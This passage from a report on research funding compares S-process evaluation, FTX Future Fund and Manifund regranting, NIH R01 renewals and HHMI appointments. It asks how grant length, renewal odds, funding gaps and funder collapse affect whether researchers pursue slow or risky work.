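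Lightcone Commons also reduces the work by letting evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. A screening team reads and labels everything first. New evaluators should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, and 20 to 30 hours on each later round. But not every applicant is guaranteed a full evaluation. If no evaluator works on Ruth's subject or recognises her name, her application may get no further than the screening team.

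### Fees and tailored applications

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3 per cent, according to Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. The fees on Ruth's $60,000 come to $3,000, which the funder pays on top of the grant. Lightcone waived both fees for the Long-Term Future Fund because Habryka was also one of that fund's managers.

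An evaluator's fee depends on the total that funders entrust to them, so it doesn't directly reward making each grant bigger. But it does make small grants poorly paid for the time they take. Suppose an evaluator directs $1.2 million and earns $24,000. If the money goes to 20 people like Ruth and each takes eight hours to assess, the evaluator earns $150 an hour. If it all goes to one institute that takes 40 hours, they earn $600 an hour. An evaluator who cares about the field may ignore the difference, but anyone relying on the fees for a living would find it hard to specialise in individuals.

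The fee also rewards evaluators for attracting more donors. Donors can read the evaluators' explanations and watch recorded debates before deciding whom to follow. This gives evaluators a reason to explain their choices well, and perhaps to avoid choices that are hard to explain. A theorist whose work only a few specialists understand could miss out on funding, as could also happen in funds whose managers worry about complaints from donors.

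Applicants can tailor their pitches too. SFF publishes the names of most of its evaluators, many of whom write publicly about AI, and an applicant needs to persuade only one of them. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether studying previously funded projects before applying would count as gaming the system. Some tailoring is harmless because it helps applicants explain their work to someone who may care about it. Tailoring does more damage when researchers change their plans to match an evaluator's opinions, because the evaluator may then mistake their agreement for independent support for those opinions.

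### Renewal when the evaluators change

Nobody in an S-process round promises to fund a project again. The funder can follow different evaluators next time, and the evaluators may not return. The method makes it easier for an unusual researcher to win a first grant, but if the researcher owes that grant to one enthusiastic evaluator, a second may depend on whether that person returns. If half the evaluators return for the next round, a researcher with one supporter has a 50 per cent chance of keeping that supporter, while a researcher with three has an 88 per cent chance of keeping at least one.

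Lightcone Commons should provide more continuity than SFF. Habryka wants evaluators to stay on between rounds and update their existing lists, and future evaluators will be able to read earlier comments that their writers made widely visible. A good explanation of why Ruth's slow project deserved support could therefore help her even after the evaluator who wrote it had left. But donors can leave before any round without giving a reason. Once they approve their final allocations, they have two months to pay, and the platform bans those who don't. This protects grants already awarded in that round but doesn't entitle the researcher to another.

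## Regranting at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

Regrantors make grants from a budget the funder provides. They often know the researcher already, which saves evaluation time. For example, someone who has mentored Ruth for an hour a week over three months has had about 12 hours to see how she thinks and copes with setbacks. That is more than three times as long as the Long-Term Future Fund could spend on an average application, and a committee would have to gather the same evidence from scratch.

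But the mentor may also be Ruth's friend, or want her help with a project. An equally capable researcher whom no regrantor has met may get nothing. And if the mentor has misjudged Ruth, few other people will look closely enough to notice.

### The Future Fund's experiment

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. At the launch it invited 21 regrantors and planned budgets of about $250,000 to a few million dollars that would expire after six months, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program*. It wanted regrantors with ideas its staff were likely to miss, and preferred those without easy access to money.

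*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported that by April the fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them. More than 50 other people could recommend grants but had no budgets of their own.

A regrantor found someone to support, agreed a plan with them and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours, but largely trusted the regrantor's view of the work. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm's offer.

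The fund also held an open call for applications, and its staff made some grants directly.

| Route | Grants by June 2022 | Total | Average grant | Grants under $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 110 |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | $390,000 | 6 |
| Staff | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 3 |

Regrantors made nearly all the small grants, including more than 20 to students for summer research. The 110 grants under $50,000 totaled $2 million, while 11 large ones totaled $23 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

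Beckstead and colleagues were more excited about regranting than about the fund's other ways of making grants. They would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the regrantors' hours. The staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, on their own judgement. The other 20 per cent, about $6 million, depended on trusting the regrantor's. The oldest grants were less than four months old, so the fund had learned how easily regrantors could find projects but very little about the quality of the research.

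The fund paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether it later funded the same projects itself. This gave regrantors, like the speculators in the S-process, a reason to choose people the next evaluator would like.

The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private. This protected them from flattery and too many requests, but researchers without contacts could not approach them. Those researchers could apply through the open call, which funded 4 per cent of more than 1,700 applications, but the fund had no plans to repeat it soon.

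Conflicts of interest also arose outside the regranting programme, in a grant the fund's staff made directly. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund gave $15 million to Longview, whose listed advisers included the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and one of the fund's advisers, William MacAskill.

### What happened to the grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day and warned that it would probably be unable to honour its commitments. *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, an article in the magazine Financial Advisor, reported that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid, citing a person familiar with the matter.

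Korbinian Kettnaker started a PhD at Cambridge in October 2022 after winning a $158,000 grant, but the money had not arrived when FTX collapsed (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February.

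Grantees who had already been paid did not know whether they could keep the money. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments made in the 90 days before a company files, and sometimes earlier ones. One student told Howcroft they were trying to return more than $150,000. A bankruptcy lawyer had heard from about a dozen recipients. None had yet received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

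Future Fund grantees could spend two years unsure whether to set money aside for repayment. *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, reports that FTX's representatives had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The representatives had decided not to pursue the smallest donations, yet many people with grants under $50,000 had received letters asking for repayment. The main deadline for court claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. One recipient then donated the full amount of their grant to charity. Another, in New Zealand, expected to wait six years for complete certainty.

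According to Financial Advisor, the research organisation MITRE and the statistics website Our World in Data had noticed warning signs months earlier and did not go ahead with grants, though neither explained what the signs were. A university or large charity can ask its lawyers to investigate a donor, but someone like Ruth would usually have to trust the funder.

Stranded grantees turned to the remaining funders, including the already busy Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy invited applications from those who worked in its areas, but warned in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* that it expected to raise its standard and might reject a sizeable fraction. It promised to consider the benefits of stability and aimed to answer within six weeks, though doubtful cases could take longer. An applicant reported that the form asked people to attach what they had sent the Future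 Fund instead of writing anything new.

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile paused most of its other grantmaking in these fields, though, according to its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it made exceptions for urgent requests that seemed very likely to meet the new standard. Open Philanthropy reports that it eventually recommended $753,162 for the career transitions of individual grantees. This is less than 1 per cent of the $90 million in broken promises, but it excludes what Open Philanthropy gave to affected organisations.

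### Renewal and the funder's survival

The Future Fund lasted less than nine months, so someone who received a 12-month grant in its first weeks could not have it renewed, however well the work was going. If a researcher's work is good enough to win renewal of a 12-month grant 80 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent chance each year that the funder fails lowers the chance of one renewal from 80 to 72 per cent, and the chance of three in a row from 51 to 37 per cent.

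The FTX Future Fund's more than 100 regrantors all drew on the same donor's money, so they lost their budgets together when FTX collapsed. Researchers had fewer independent sources of support than the number of regrantors suggested. The collapse also led other funders to raise their standards, just as researchers needed to replace the lost funding.

Longer grants protect against this risk only if the funder pays early. Kettnaker was expecting years of support and received nothing. A researcher paid in full in March 2022 had the money well before the 90-day period in which payments were most exposed to repayment claims. If a funder pays a three-year grant in annual instalments, the researcher still depends on the funder surviving until the last payment.

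### Manifund's public version

Manifund started its regranting programme in July 2023, crediting the Future Fund with pioneering the model. It announced that it planned to give about $2 million in six months. Applicants publicly post a proposal with a minimum and a maximum sum, and anyone can comment or offer money. The offers take effect only if the project reaches its minimum and Manifund approves it. Regrantors can also approach potential recipients themselves. Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount and the regrantor's explanation. It recommends sending grants that are unsuitable for publication to other funders.

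For 2025, Manifund initially named ten regrantors with budgets of at least $100,000 each. Most also worked elsewhere in the field, including Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Joel Becker at METR, which evaluates AI systems. When necessary, Manifund can pay within a week of a regrantor's recommendation.

Manifund would like regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on the work, or 60 hours a year for each $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund used about 33 hours per $100,000 in the year to March 2023. If Manifund's regrantors work those hours, regranting uses more expert time per dollar, spread among people who already follow the research. Some of that time goes to mentoring.

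Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants, worth about $2 million, from April 2025 to June 2026. They average under $14,000, less than three months of Ruth's stipend. A quarter of the money went to two organisations, the research group Forethought and Lightcone Infrastructure. Marius Hobbhahn had intended his budget for individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers, but he gave $25,000, about half of what remained, to Lightcone. Regrantors may struggle to find enough individuals to fund, or may lack the time to look for them.

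Public explanations of grants reveal some conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla, who gave Lightcone $50,000, disclosed working for an organisation that had new projects with Lightcone. Readers can take this conflict into account, but they can't tell whether a regrantor without it would have made the same grant.

Publicity also encourages regrantors to follow each other. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that two regrantors added money to the first Timaeus grant because Evan Hubinger had funded and endorsed it. Support from the three regrantors was therefore weaker evidence than three independent decisions would have been. To reach people outside its network, Manifund is considering paid referrals or a database of everyone in AI safety that language models would search for possible applicants.

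### Joseph Bloom's grant

Joseph Bloom had worked independently for about six months when he asked Manifund's donors to support his research in 2023. He wanted to understand the internal workings of small AI models trained to act in simple grid worlds, as a step towards detecting dangerous goals in larger models. The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave the first $25,000. Manifund can pay quickly, but Bloom had to wait about a month for a second supporter. A private donor, Dylan Mavrides, then gave another $25,000, which brought the project to its minimum funding goal, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

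Abramovitch made another grant that summer, $30,000 for Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple to study a way of steering AI models. He wrote that Thiergart "was clearly able to articulate why the project is a good idea", which people often struggle to do. He also cited her talent, positive reviews and Dalrymple's reputation. Manifund soon raised Abramovitch's budget by $50,000 in recognition of his grants, before anyone could know how the research would turn out.

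Bloom reported to his funders in unusual detail. In an update on Manifund, he described several negative results and two published posts, and admitted that progress had been slower than expected. Other researchers had suggested he might need to change direction. Abramovitch and Mavrides agreed to his request to switch to sparse autoencoders, a new technique for breaking a model's internal activity into concepts people can recognise.

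Lightspeed Grants, not Manifund, paid for Bloom's next six months. He expected to have "results that justify further funding" by the end of that period. He released software that many other researchers now use, and later led work on model transparency at UK AISI.

Bloom left a slow problem for a more productive one while living on short grants. He might have switched with three years of funding too, because he thought the new technique was much better and experienced researchers agreed. His case is better evidence that funders who know a project well can let a researcher change it without a new application than that short grants encourage researchers to switch.

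### The record of Manifund's grants

Manifund has mostly evaluated its grants by describing the best ones. Its 2026 appeal values the first Timaeus grant at $7.6 million, 53 times what it cost. This estimate treats later funding as if it raised the value of shares in a start-up. On this measure, that one grant was worth more than the programme's total spending of $5.2 million. Manifund also asked the AI system Claude to rank all its regrants in retrospect, and used six of the top eight as its examples.

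One of these was a $7,200 grant from Becker in 2023, which paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Becker thought it was "preposterous" that a leading expert was unsure whether to ask for such modest support. A regrantor can help people like Long, who might never have applied. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

There seems to be no outside review of the programme that also counts the failures. The Future Fund had planned to review its regrants systematically after October 2022, but it collapsed within weeks. Such a review would be easier for Manifund than it was for the Long-Term Future Fund, because Manifund's records name every project and many grantees post updates.

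### Speed, publicity and long agendas

Fast decisions give slow research more time to produce results. Suppose Ruth can get an answer and payment in a week, and allows three more weeks in case of delay. A six-month grant then gives her an evidence window of about five months instead of three. If her problem takes eight months on average, her chance of having a result in time rises from 31 to 46 per cent. A 12-month grant with slow decisions gives her a 68 per cent chance, so in this example doubling the length of the grant helps more than speeding up the decision.

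A regrantor can also fund the same work more than once. Thomas Larsen gave $30,000 in June 2025 and $10,000 in January 2026 to a project on acausal interactions, in which agents that cannot communicate take each other's likely decisions into account. The subject is hard to explain in a public pitch, and Larsen relied partly on positive references from several trusted people, as Habryka did with Vanessa Kosoy.

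In November 2025, Larsen gave Thane Ruthenis $40,000 for a theoretical agenda that could take three to five years. The grant was enough for one year at the rate Ruthenis had asked for. In another Manifund proposal, Ruthenis described about two years of work and sought between $22,500 and $180,000. The smaller sum would pay for three months, the shortest period in which Ruthenis expected meaningful progress. Ruthenis's comments on LessWrong had consistently impressed one person who offered money. Public writing can therefore attract support for a theory that few donors can assess, though this favours researchers who write well and often.

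These cases show that public regranting can fund abstract research, but not how many researchers chose a subject that was easier to pitch. Regrantors also cannot promise several years of support when their own budgets last a year. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* proposed $50,000 for each person on its 2026 list if Manifund first raised $2 million. Funding Ruthenis for another year would take four fifths of that amount.

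## Renewal of NIH research grants

AI safety funders have made too few renewals, and published too little about the requests they refused, for anyone to measure whether their decisions disfavor risky research. The NIH decides thousands of renewals a year and publishes a list of the grants it renews. Its standard grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years and pays for a laboratory's staff and materials, and often for part of the lead scientist's salary.

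### How an investigator renews an R01

As an R01 grant runs out, the lead scientist, or principal investigator, can apply for several more years of funding for the same project. A panel of experts called a study section scores the application on its significance, innovation and approach, and on the investigator and the institution. Each of the NIH's 27 institutes and centres then funds applications in order of score until its money runs out. Institute directors can depart from this order, for example to balance their portfolios, but they usually follow it.

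The panel also considers what the project has achieved, judging mainly by papers that acknowledge the grant. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) reports that investigators usually start applying about a year before the money ends, which leaves time to revise and resubmit a rejected application. The panel for a five-year grant therefore sees about four years of results and misses later ones. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) found that 21 per cent of the papers acknowledging an R01 came out more than a year after the grant ended.

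In 2015 the NIH funded 34.5 per cent of applications to renew an R01 and 16.1 per cent of applications for a new one. Everyone who applies for a renewal has already won a grant, so the higher success rate doesn't mean that renewals are held to a lower standard.

Within each grant period, the NIH releases the money one year at a time. The investigator submits a standard progress report, and the NIH issues a "non-competing continuation" without making the project compete against others again. People call both this step and competitive renewal "renewal", but an investigator who does the promised work can normally expect the yearly money, whereas most applications for competitive renewal fail.

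### Risk and renewal in 103,164 grant periods

Pierre Azoulay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Wesley Greenblatt of Boston Children's Hospital examined 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015. Almost all the grants were R01s or close equivalents, and 45 per cent of the periods ended in a competitive renewal. They could not see rejected applications, so they asked whether funded projects that looked riskier were less likely to win renewal. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers that acknowledged each grant.

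They measure extreme outcomes by the gap in citation percentile between a grant's most and least cited papers, ranking each paper against others of the same age. A grant whose papers range from the 10th to the 98th percentile scores 88. They reason that risky projects produce both breakthroughs and failures.

A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it but not the earlier work it drew on, and as consolidating what was already known if they cite both. Azoulay and Greenblatt took each grant's most disruptive paper and ranked it against all papers from the same year in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

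Pivoting and standing out are both calculated from the subject terms that professional indexers attach to each paper, about 12 on average. Pivoting is the share of term pairs that did not appear in the investigator's work in the previous five years. If someone who has always studied zebrafish hearts publishes a paper on zebrafish sleep, the pair "zebrafish" and "sleep" counts as new. Standing out is the share of term pairs that appeared in no other funded proposal considered by the same institute and panel that year.

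Riskier grants may differ from safer ones in other ways, so Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the investigator's career age, gender, degree, past citations and past NIH funding, and for the institution's NIH funding. They also adjusted for the year, the length of the grant period, and the institute and panel that handled the grant.

The table shows, in percentage points, how the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest grants differ from those of grants in between. The last column also adjusts for how much the investigator published during the grant and in which journals.

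| Measure of risk | Safest grants | Riskiest grants | Gap | Gap after adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Before adjustment for publications, the renewal rate was between 10 and 24 per cent lower for the riskiest grants than for the safest. On three of the measures, the safest and riskiest grants are the bottom and top tenths. For disruption, the safest group contains only grants whose most disruptive paper ranked in the bottom tenth of all papers that year. This group is probably small, because its estimate is three times less precise than the riskiest group's. Most of the gap for disruption, the largest in the table, therefore comes from the higher renewal rate of a few very cautious grants. After adjustment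 for publications, the most disruptive grants were no less likely to be renewed than those in the middle.

It is unclear whether the figures adjusted for publications are better than the unadjusted ones. Without the adjustment, a penalty for low productivity may look like a penalty for taking risks. But taking risks can reduce what an investigator publishes, and the panel reads those publications, so adjusting for them may hide part of the penalty for risk.

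Grants for novel work, meaning those whose papers used pairs of terms that had first appeared together in the previous three years, were more likely than average to be renewed. The increase was about as large as the decrease for risky grants. An idea can be new without being risky to test. For example, most doctors disagreed when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers, but the two researchers could look for the bacterium in patients.

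### New investigators

The penalty was larger for new investigators, meaning those on their first R01-type grant. For the same increase in risk, their chance of renewal fell by about 15 per cent more than other investigators' on the disruption measure, 25 per cent more for pivoting, 32 per cent more for extreme outcomes and 80 per cent more for standing out. The difference for disruption is statistically weak, and the difference for pivoting is not significant after the adjustment for publications. Standing out does not seem to have lowered the chance of renewal for members of the National Academy of Sciences.

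Azoulay and Greenblatt consider this pattern a sign that the penalty is excessive. They argue that discouraging risk is most likely to stop useful exploration when evaluators know little about a project's value. A panel could reply that it has little besides papers to judge a newcomer by, so it learns more about ability from a newcomer's uneven set of papers than it would from the same papers by a famous scientist.

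They also tested whether the risky grants that won renewal turned out better than the safe ones, as one would expect if panels held risky ones to a higher standard. Patents cited papers from the renewed grants with the most extreme outcomes about 46 per cent more often than papers from grants in the middle, and papers from the most disruptive grants more than twice as often. But the same papers determine both a grant's risk score and its patent citations, so one famous paper can raise both. The difference for extreme outcomes disappeared after the adjustment for publications.

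### How the study has changed

*Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (Azoulay, 2023) estimated gaps of 7.7 points for pivoting and 6.1 for standing out. By February 2025, these estimates had fallen to 6.9 and 4.0, while the other two had not changed.

In February 2025, Azoulay and Greenblatt's abstract used "risk" to mean uncertainty about whether a project could succeed. They have since rewritten the abstract and now define risk as "an ex ante choice" to work on a project whose possible outcomes are wider or less well understood than those of the alternatives. This is closer to what people usually mean by taking a risk, but it is harder to capture with the four measures, which all rely on papers written after the choice. For example, a cautious project can also produce one good paper and one that nobody reads.

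The new abstract still reports lower renewal rates on all four measures and a sharper penalty for new investigators. For novel research, it now states only that the penalty "tends to be sharper". It no longer describes the results as consistent with scientists' belief that institutions do too little to encourage exploration. Azoulay's March 2026 *Curriculum Vitæ* lists the paper as "Revisions requested", so the February 2025 figures given here may change again.

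### What the correlation leaves open

The data don't distinguish investigators whom the NIH refused from those who never applied. Someone who pivots to a better topic may let the old grant lapse and seek a new one, which would look like a penalty for pivoting even if no panel objected. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that most investigators do apply, because the 34.5 per cent success rate for renewal applications in 2015 is close to the 35.9 per cent of grants in their sample that won renewal that year. But investigators can resubmit, and if everyone who applied had two independent tries at 34.5 per cent, 57 per cent would eventually succeed. A renewal rate of 35.9 per cent would then mean that more than a third of investigators had never applied.

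A panel might also dislike pivots because the investigator abandoned the plan it had approved. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked separately at grants whose original proposals had announced a change of direction, and concluded that the penalty was about the same. In the February 2025 version, however, the figures for this group are identical to those for the whole sample, including the count of 101,336 grant periods, so they can't show whether abandoning the approved plan contributes to the penalty.

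Some unmeasured quality, such as how well a laboratory is run, could cause both uneven papers and failed applications. Azoulay and Greenblatt calculated that such factors would have to be more strongly related to risk than everything they had adjusted for in order to explain the penalty away. This makes the association hard to dismiss, but they do not claim it is causal.

Other gaps in the data probably make the penalty look too small. The study leaves out grants that produced no papers, including the complete failures. It also leaves out risky projects that panels rejected at the start or that scientists never proposed because they expected rejection.

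Even if panels penalize work because it is risky, that would not show that investigators respond by choosing safer problems, or that longer grants would change their choices. The comparison of NIH and Howard Hughes scientists addresses that second question more directly.

### Four proposed trials

Azoulay proposed in 2023 that the NIH run randomised trials. In the one most relevant to grant length, the NIH would tell a random group of R01 holders, when they learn of their award, that their grants will last one to five years longer than planned. Nothing else would change, so if this group took more risks than other R01 holders, the longer horizon would be the reason. The NIH has given some scientists longer support through a programme called MERIT, but it chose them from the top 2 per cent of scores, and Azoulay knew of no rigorous evaluation of the programme.

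In another trial, the NIH would tell some R01 holders in advance to leave preliminary data out of their renewal applications. They would then have less reason to choose work that produces early results. The NIH could also excuse a random group from yearly progress reports and encourage them to follow their research wherever it led.

The remaining proposal would have some panels use quadratic voting. Each reviewer gets a fixed number of points, and the points used on a grant proposal equal the square of the number of votes cast for it, so one vote uses 1 point and three votes use 9. A reviewer who feels strongly about one grant proposal can give it more votes by giving up votes on others.

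Azoulay expected longer grants to be expensive to test and the other changes to be cheap. The voting trial could produce results as soon as the panels had met, while the other trials would take a full grant period. All four trials need a trustworthy measure of risk, and nobody had yet checked Azoulay's measures against outside evidence. He suggested comparing them with experts' judgements and panels' scores.

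### Divided scores and averages

Funding agencies usually average reviewers' scores, and this voting rule can favor a proposal that every reviewer finds quite good over one that divides them. Suppose five reviewers score proposals out of 10, and the funder supports those that average at least 7. A proposal that receives 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8 averages 7.2 and is funded. One that receives 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2 averages 6.8 and is rejected, even though three of the five reviewers think it is outstanding.

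A funder could give proposals that divide reviewers a better chance by adding to each proposal's average score a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The standard deviation is 0.4 for the first proposal and 3.5 for the second. Adding a fifth of it gives totals of 7.3 and 7.5, so the second proposal moves ahead.

In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) ran a discrete choice experiment, which infers how much people value each feature of an option from the choices they make. A large sample of active biomedical researchers chose which projects to fund given the reviewers' scores. They valued a high average, but they also systematically preferred projects that divided the reviewers. This preference was stronger among those who knew the most about a proposal's subject. It weakened but didn't disappear as budgets became tighter.

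Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to earlier studies that had imitated NIH review. Using them would have changed marginal funding decisions for 10 per cent of projects, worth billions of dollars a year. The experiment is good evidence of what scientists say they would fund, but their choices had no consequences for them, and the experiment doesn't show that the projects they preferred would produce better research.

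Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of a bold idea. A proposal can divide reviewers because some of them noticed a fatal error. But Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, describe evidence that reviewers judge risky proposals negatively and that a proposal's strengths do not fully make up for its perceived weaknesses. The risks include an investigator's move to a new area, which is close to what Azoulay and Greenblatt call pivoting. They suggest that funders give more weight to enthusiastic support than to the average, as the S-process does by letting one evaluator fund a project.

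### Late renewals and laboratory staff

Money for a renewal can arrive after the current grant has ended. One large NIH institute tells applicants that funding typically takes 8 to 20 months from the application deadline, even if the first attempt succeeds. An investigator who applies a year before the grant ends can therefore win renewal and still face an eight-month gap in funding.

Tham and colleagues studied R01 grants that investigators renewed between 2005 and 2018. More than 20 per cent had a funding gap of over 30 days. The researchers used university records to identify the people each grant supported, and tax records to follow their jobs and earnings.

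The researchers compared staff in laboratories that had a funding gap with staff in similar laboratories whose renewed money arrived without one. The two groups might have differed from the start, so they measured the change in each group's outcomes after the old grant was due to expire and took the difference. The groups' outcomes had followed similar trends before that date.

In laboratories with only one R01, a gap made staff 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent, more likely to have no US job. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of the additional people without US jobs seem to have left the country for good, and they were 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20 per cent less than their counterparts in laboratories without a gap. The earnings figure is less certain because it covers only people who had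 a US job every year afterwards, who may not be typical.

Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers suffered most, with their probability of not working in the United States rising by 6.1 percentage points, or about 60 per cent. The funding gaps had no measurable effect on the jobs of faculty, who usually have long contracts. In laboratories with several R01s, staff of every rank were unaffected, presumably because another grant could pay them during the gap.

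Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. When a gap begins, a laboratory doesn't know how long it will last or whether the grant will be renewed at all, so staff may start looking for work immediately. One investigator told Tham and colleagues that a technician had already moved to a new job by the time the laboratory secured its funding.

This is stronger causal evidence than Azoulay and Greenblatt have for risk. Every laboratory in the comparison eventually won its renewal, and the results held after the researchers accounted for how many times each investigator resubmitted. The study measured careers rather than choice of problem, but a scientist who could lose a trained team to a short funding gap has good reason to propose work that a panel will approve quickly.

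### The delays of 2025 and 2026

The yearly continuations have also become less reliable since early 2025. The NIH issues about 50,000 of them a year, and Scott and Ross (2026) report in *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* that before 2025 fewer than 1,000 a year came more than 60 days late. There were 912 such delays in the 2023 fiscal year and about 2,600 in 2025, or roughly 5 per cent of the total. The pace in 2026 was slightly higher. Between 20 January 2025 and 23 June 2026, 3,672 projects had gaps of at least 60 days, and 407 were still waiting at the end of that period.

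Delays varied widely between institutes. Before 2025, a typical institute was this late with 2 per cent of its continuations, and the worst institute with 6 per cent. In the first part of the 2026 fiscal year, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute was late with 23 per cent, and the Fogarty International Center, which supports global health research, with 42 per cent.

Scott and Ross found no clear pattern in which topics or recipients had to wait. They point to the loss of more than 20 per cent of NIH staff and to new layers of political review, which slow grants even when reviewers have no objection. In 2025 the NIH ended 39 grants after long waits.

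These investigators had already won their competitions and were partway through their projects. Tham and colleagues studied gaps between grant periods, so their estimates may not apply exactly to delays within a grant, but a laboratory with one grant has the same difficulty paying its staff in either case. The delays also weaken one advantage of a long grant, because an investigator with a five-year award can't plan with confidence if the money for the third year may arrive months late.

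### From laboratories to individual researchers

The NIH results make it more likely that short individual grants penalise risky work, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the penalty. R01 holders are established scientists, on average almost 19 years past their final degree, and most have a university post and other funding. Only 40 per cent of the papers they published during a grant period acknowledged that grant.

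Ruth would have no such protection. She would choose her own problem, as a principal investigator does, but a funding gap would affect her more like a postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory with one R01. She is also a newcomer, and new investigators faced the larger penalty for risk.

Researchers on short grants also face renewal more often. When risk is measured by extreme outcomes, about 51 per cent of the safest R01s were renewed, compared with about 42 per cent of the riskiest. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that the penalty for risk shrinks at later renewals. If both rates stayed the same, the safest projects would have a 14 per cent chance of winning three renewals in a row, and the riskiest 7 per cent. Those three decisions would be spread over 12 to 15 years for an R01 holder, but over only three years for a researcher on 12-month grants, who would have less than a year of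 work to show each time.

The NIH's shorter grant, the R21, is a closer comparison. A policy paper from Brookings (2023) argues that R21s are too small and short to encourage risky research. Scientists use them to prepare for an R01 application, so they have a strong incentive to publish quickly. The argument is plausible, though it doesn't rest on a measured effect, and it also applies to a researcher who uses a six-month grant to qualify for the next one.

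Other differences should make the penalty smaller for individuals. Many AI safety funders expect most of their grants to fail, and some let one enthusiastic person approve a grant. Their evaluators can talk to the researcher and read unfinished work, so they can see progress even in a year without a paper. A regrantor can also agree to a change of direction during the grant, as Joseph Bloom's funders did, while an NIH panel may not consider such a change until years after it happened.

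Individuals also have less to lose in one respect if a renewal is refused. An R01 holder whose risky project fails may have to lay off a whole laboratory, whereas Ruth would lose only her own income and could probably return to programming. That may make her more willing to try a difficult problem, but it also makes it easier for her to leave the field if her grant isn't renewed.

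## Long appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit in Maryland, appoints biomedical scientists for seven years at a time and renews most appointments. NIH panels renew risky projects less often than safe ones, but an HHMI scientist can fail for several years and still expect to keep a laboratory. Economists have therefore compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded ones to see whether security leads scientists to take more risks.

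### Terms of appointment

HHMI employs its investigators and pays their salaries and research budgets, but they keep their university posts and laboratories. HHMI can renew their terms indefinitely. A panel assesses the work and HHMI's scientific leaders decide whether to renew, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*. Each investigator receives about $11 million over seven years, according to Montanari's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program* (2024). Candidates need at least seven years' experience as independent faculty. The competition takes place every five years, according to UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions*.

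The scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, whom economists have studied, had less generous terms than later appointees. HHMI has since extended the first term from five years to seven, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. Each university used to nominate candidates for a few places, but by 2019 scientists could apply directly, according to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019).

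| | HHMI, 1993–95 appointees | HHMI now | NIH R01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | 5 years | 7 years | usually 4 or 5 years |
| Route in | nomination by a university | direct application | application for a specific project |
| After a failed review | 2 more years of support | 2 more years of support | funding stops |

An investigator who fails a review keeps a full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two more years, which gives them time to find other funding, according to HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options*. They can also leave early and have HHMI give their university the remaining salary and budget, up to $1.5 million, to continue their research. Investigators who have passed two reviews can ask for a final five years instead of another review. They have to decide at least a year ahead, and if they choose the review and fail, they get only two years.

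José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, puts HHMI's renewal rate at more than 80 per cent and the median length of support at 16 years. At 80 per cent, an investigator has a 64 per cent chance of passing two consecutive reviews. Of the NIH grant periods that Azoulay and Greenblatt studied, 45 per cent ended in renewal, which would give a 20 per cent chance of two consecutive renewals. HHMI and the NIH therefore differ more in their renewal rates than in the length of their terms.

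HHMI's first review also seems lenient. Investigators from the 1990s thought reviewers cared more about whether they had started uncertain new projects than about what they had achieved. The second review depended much more on performance.

### Funding people instead of projects

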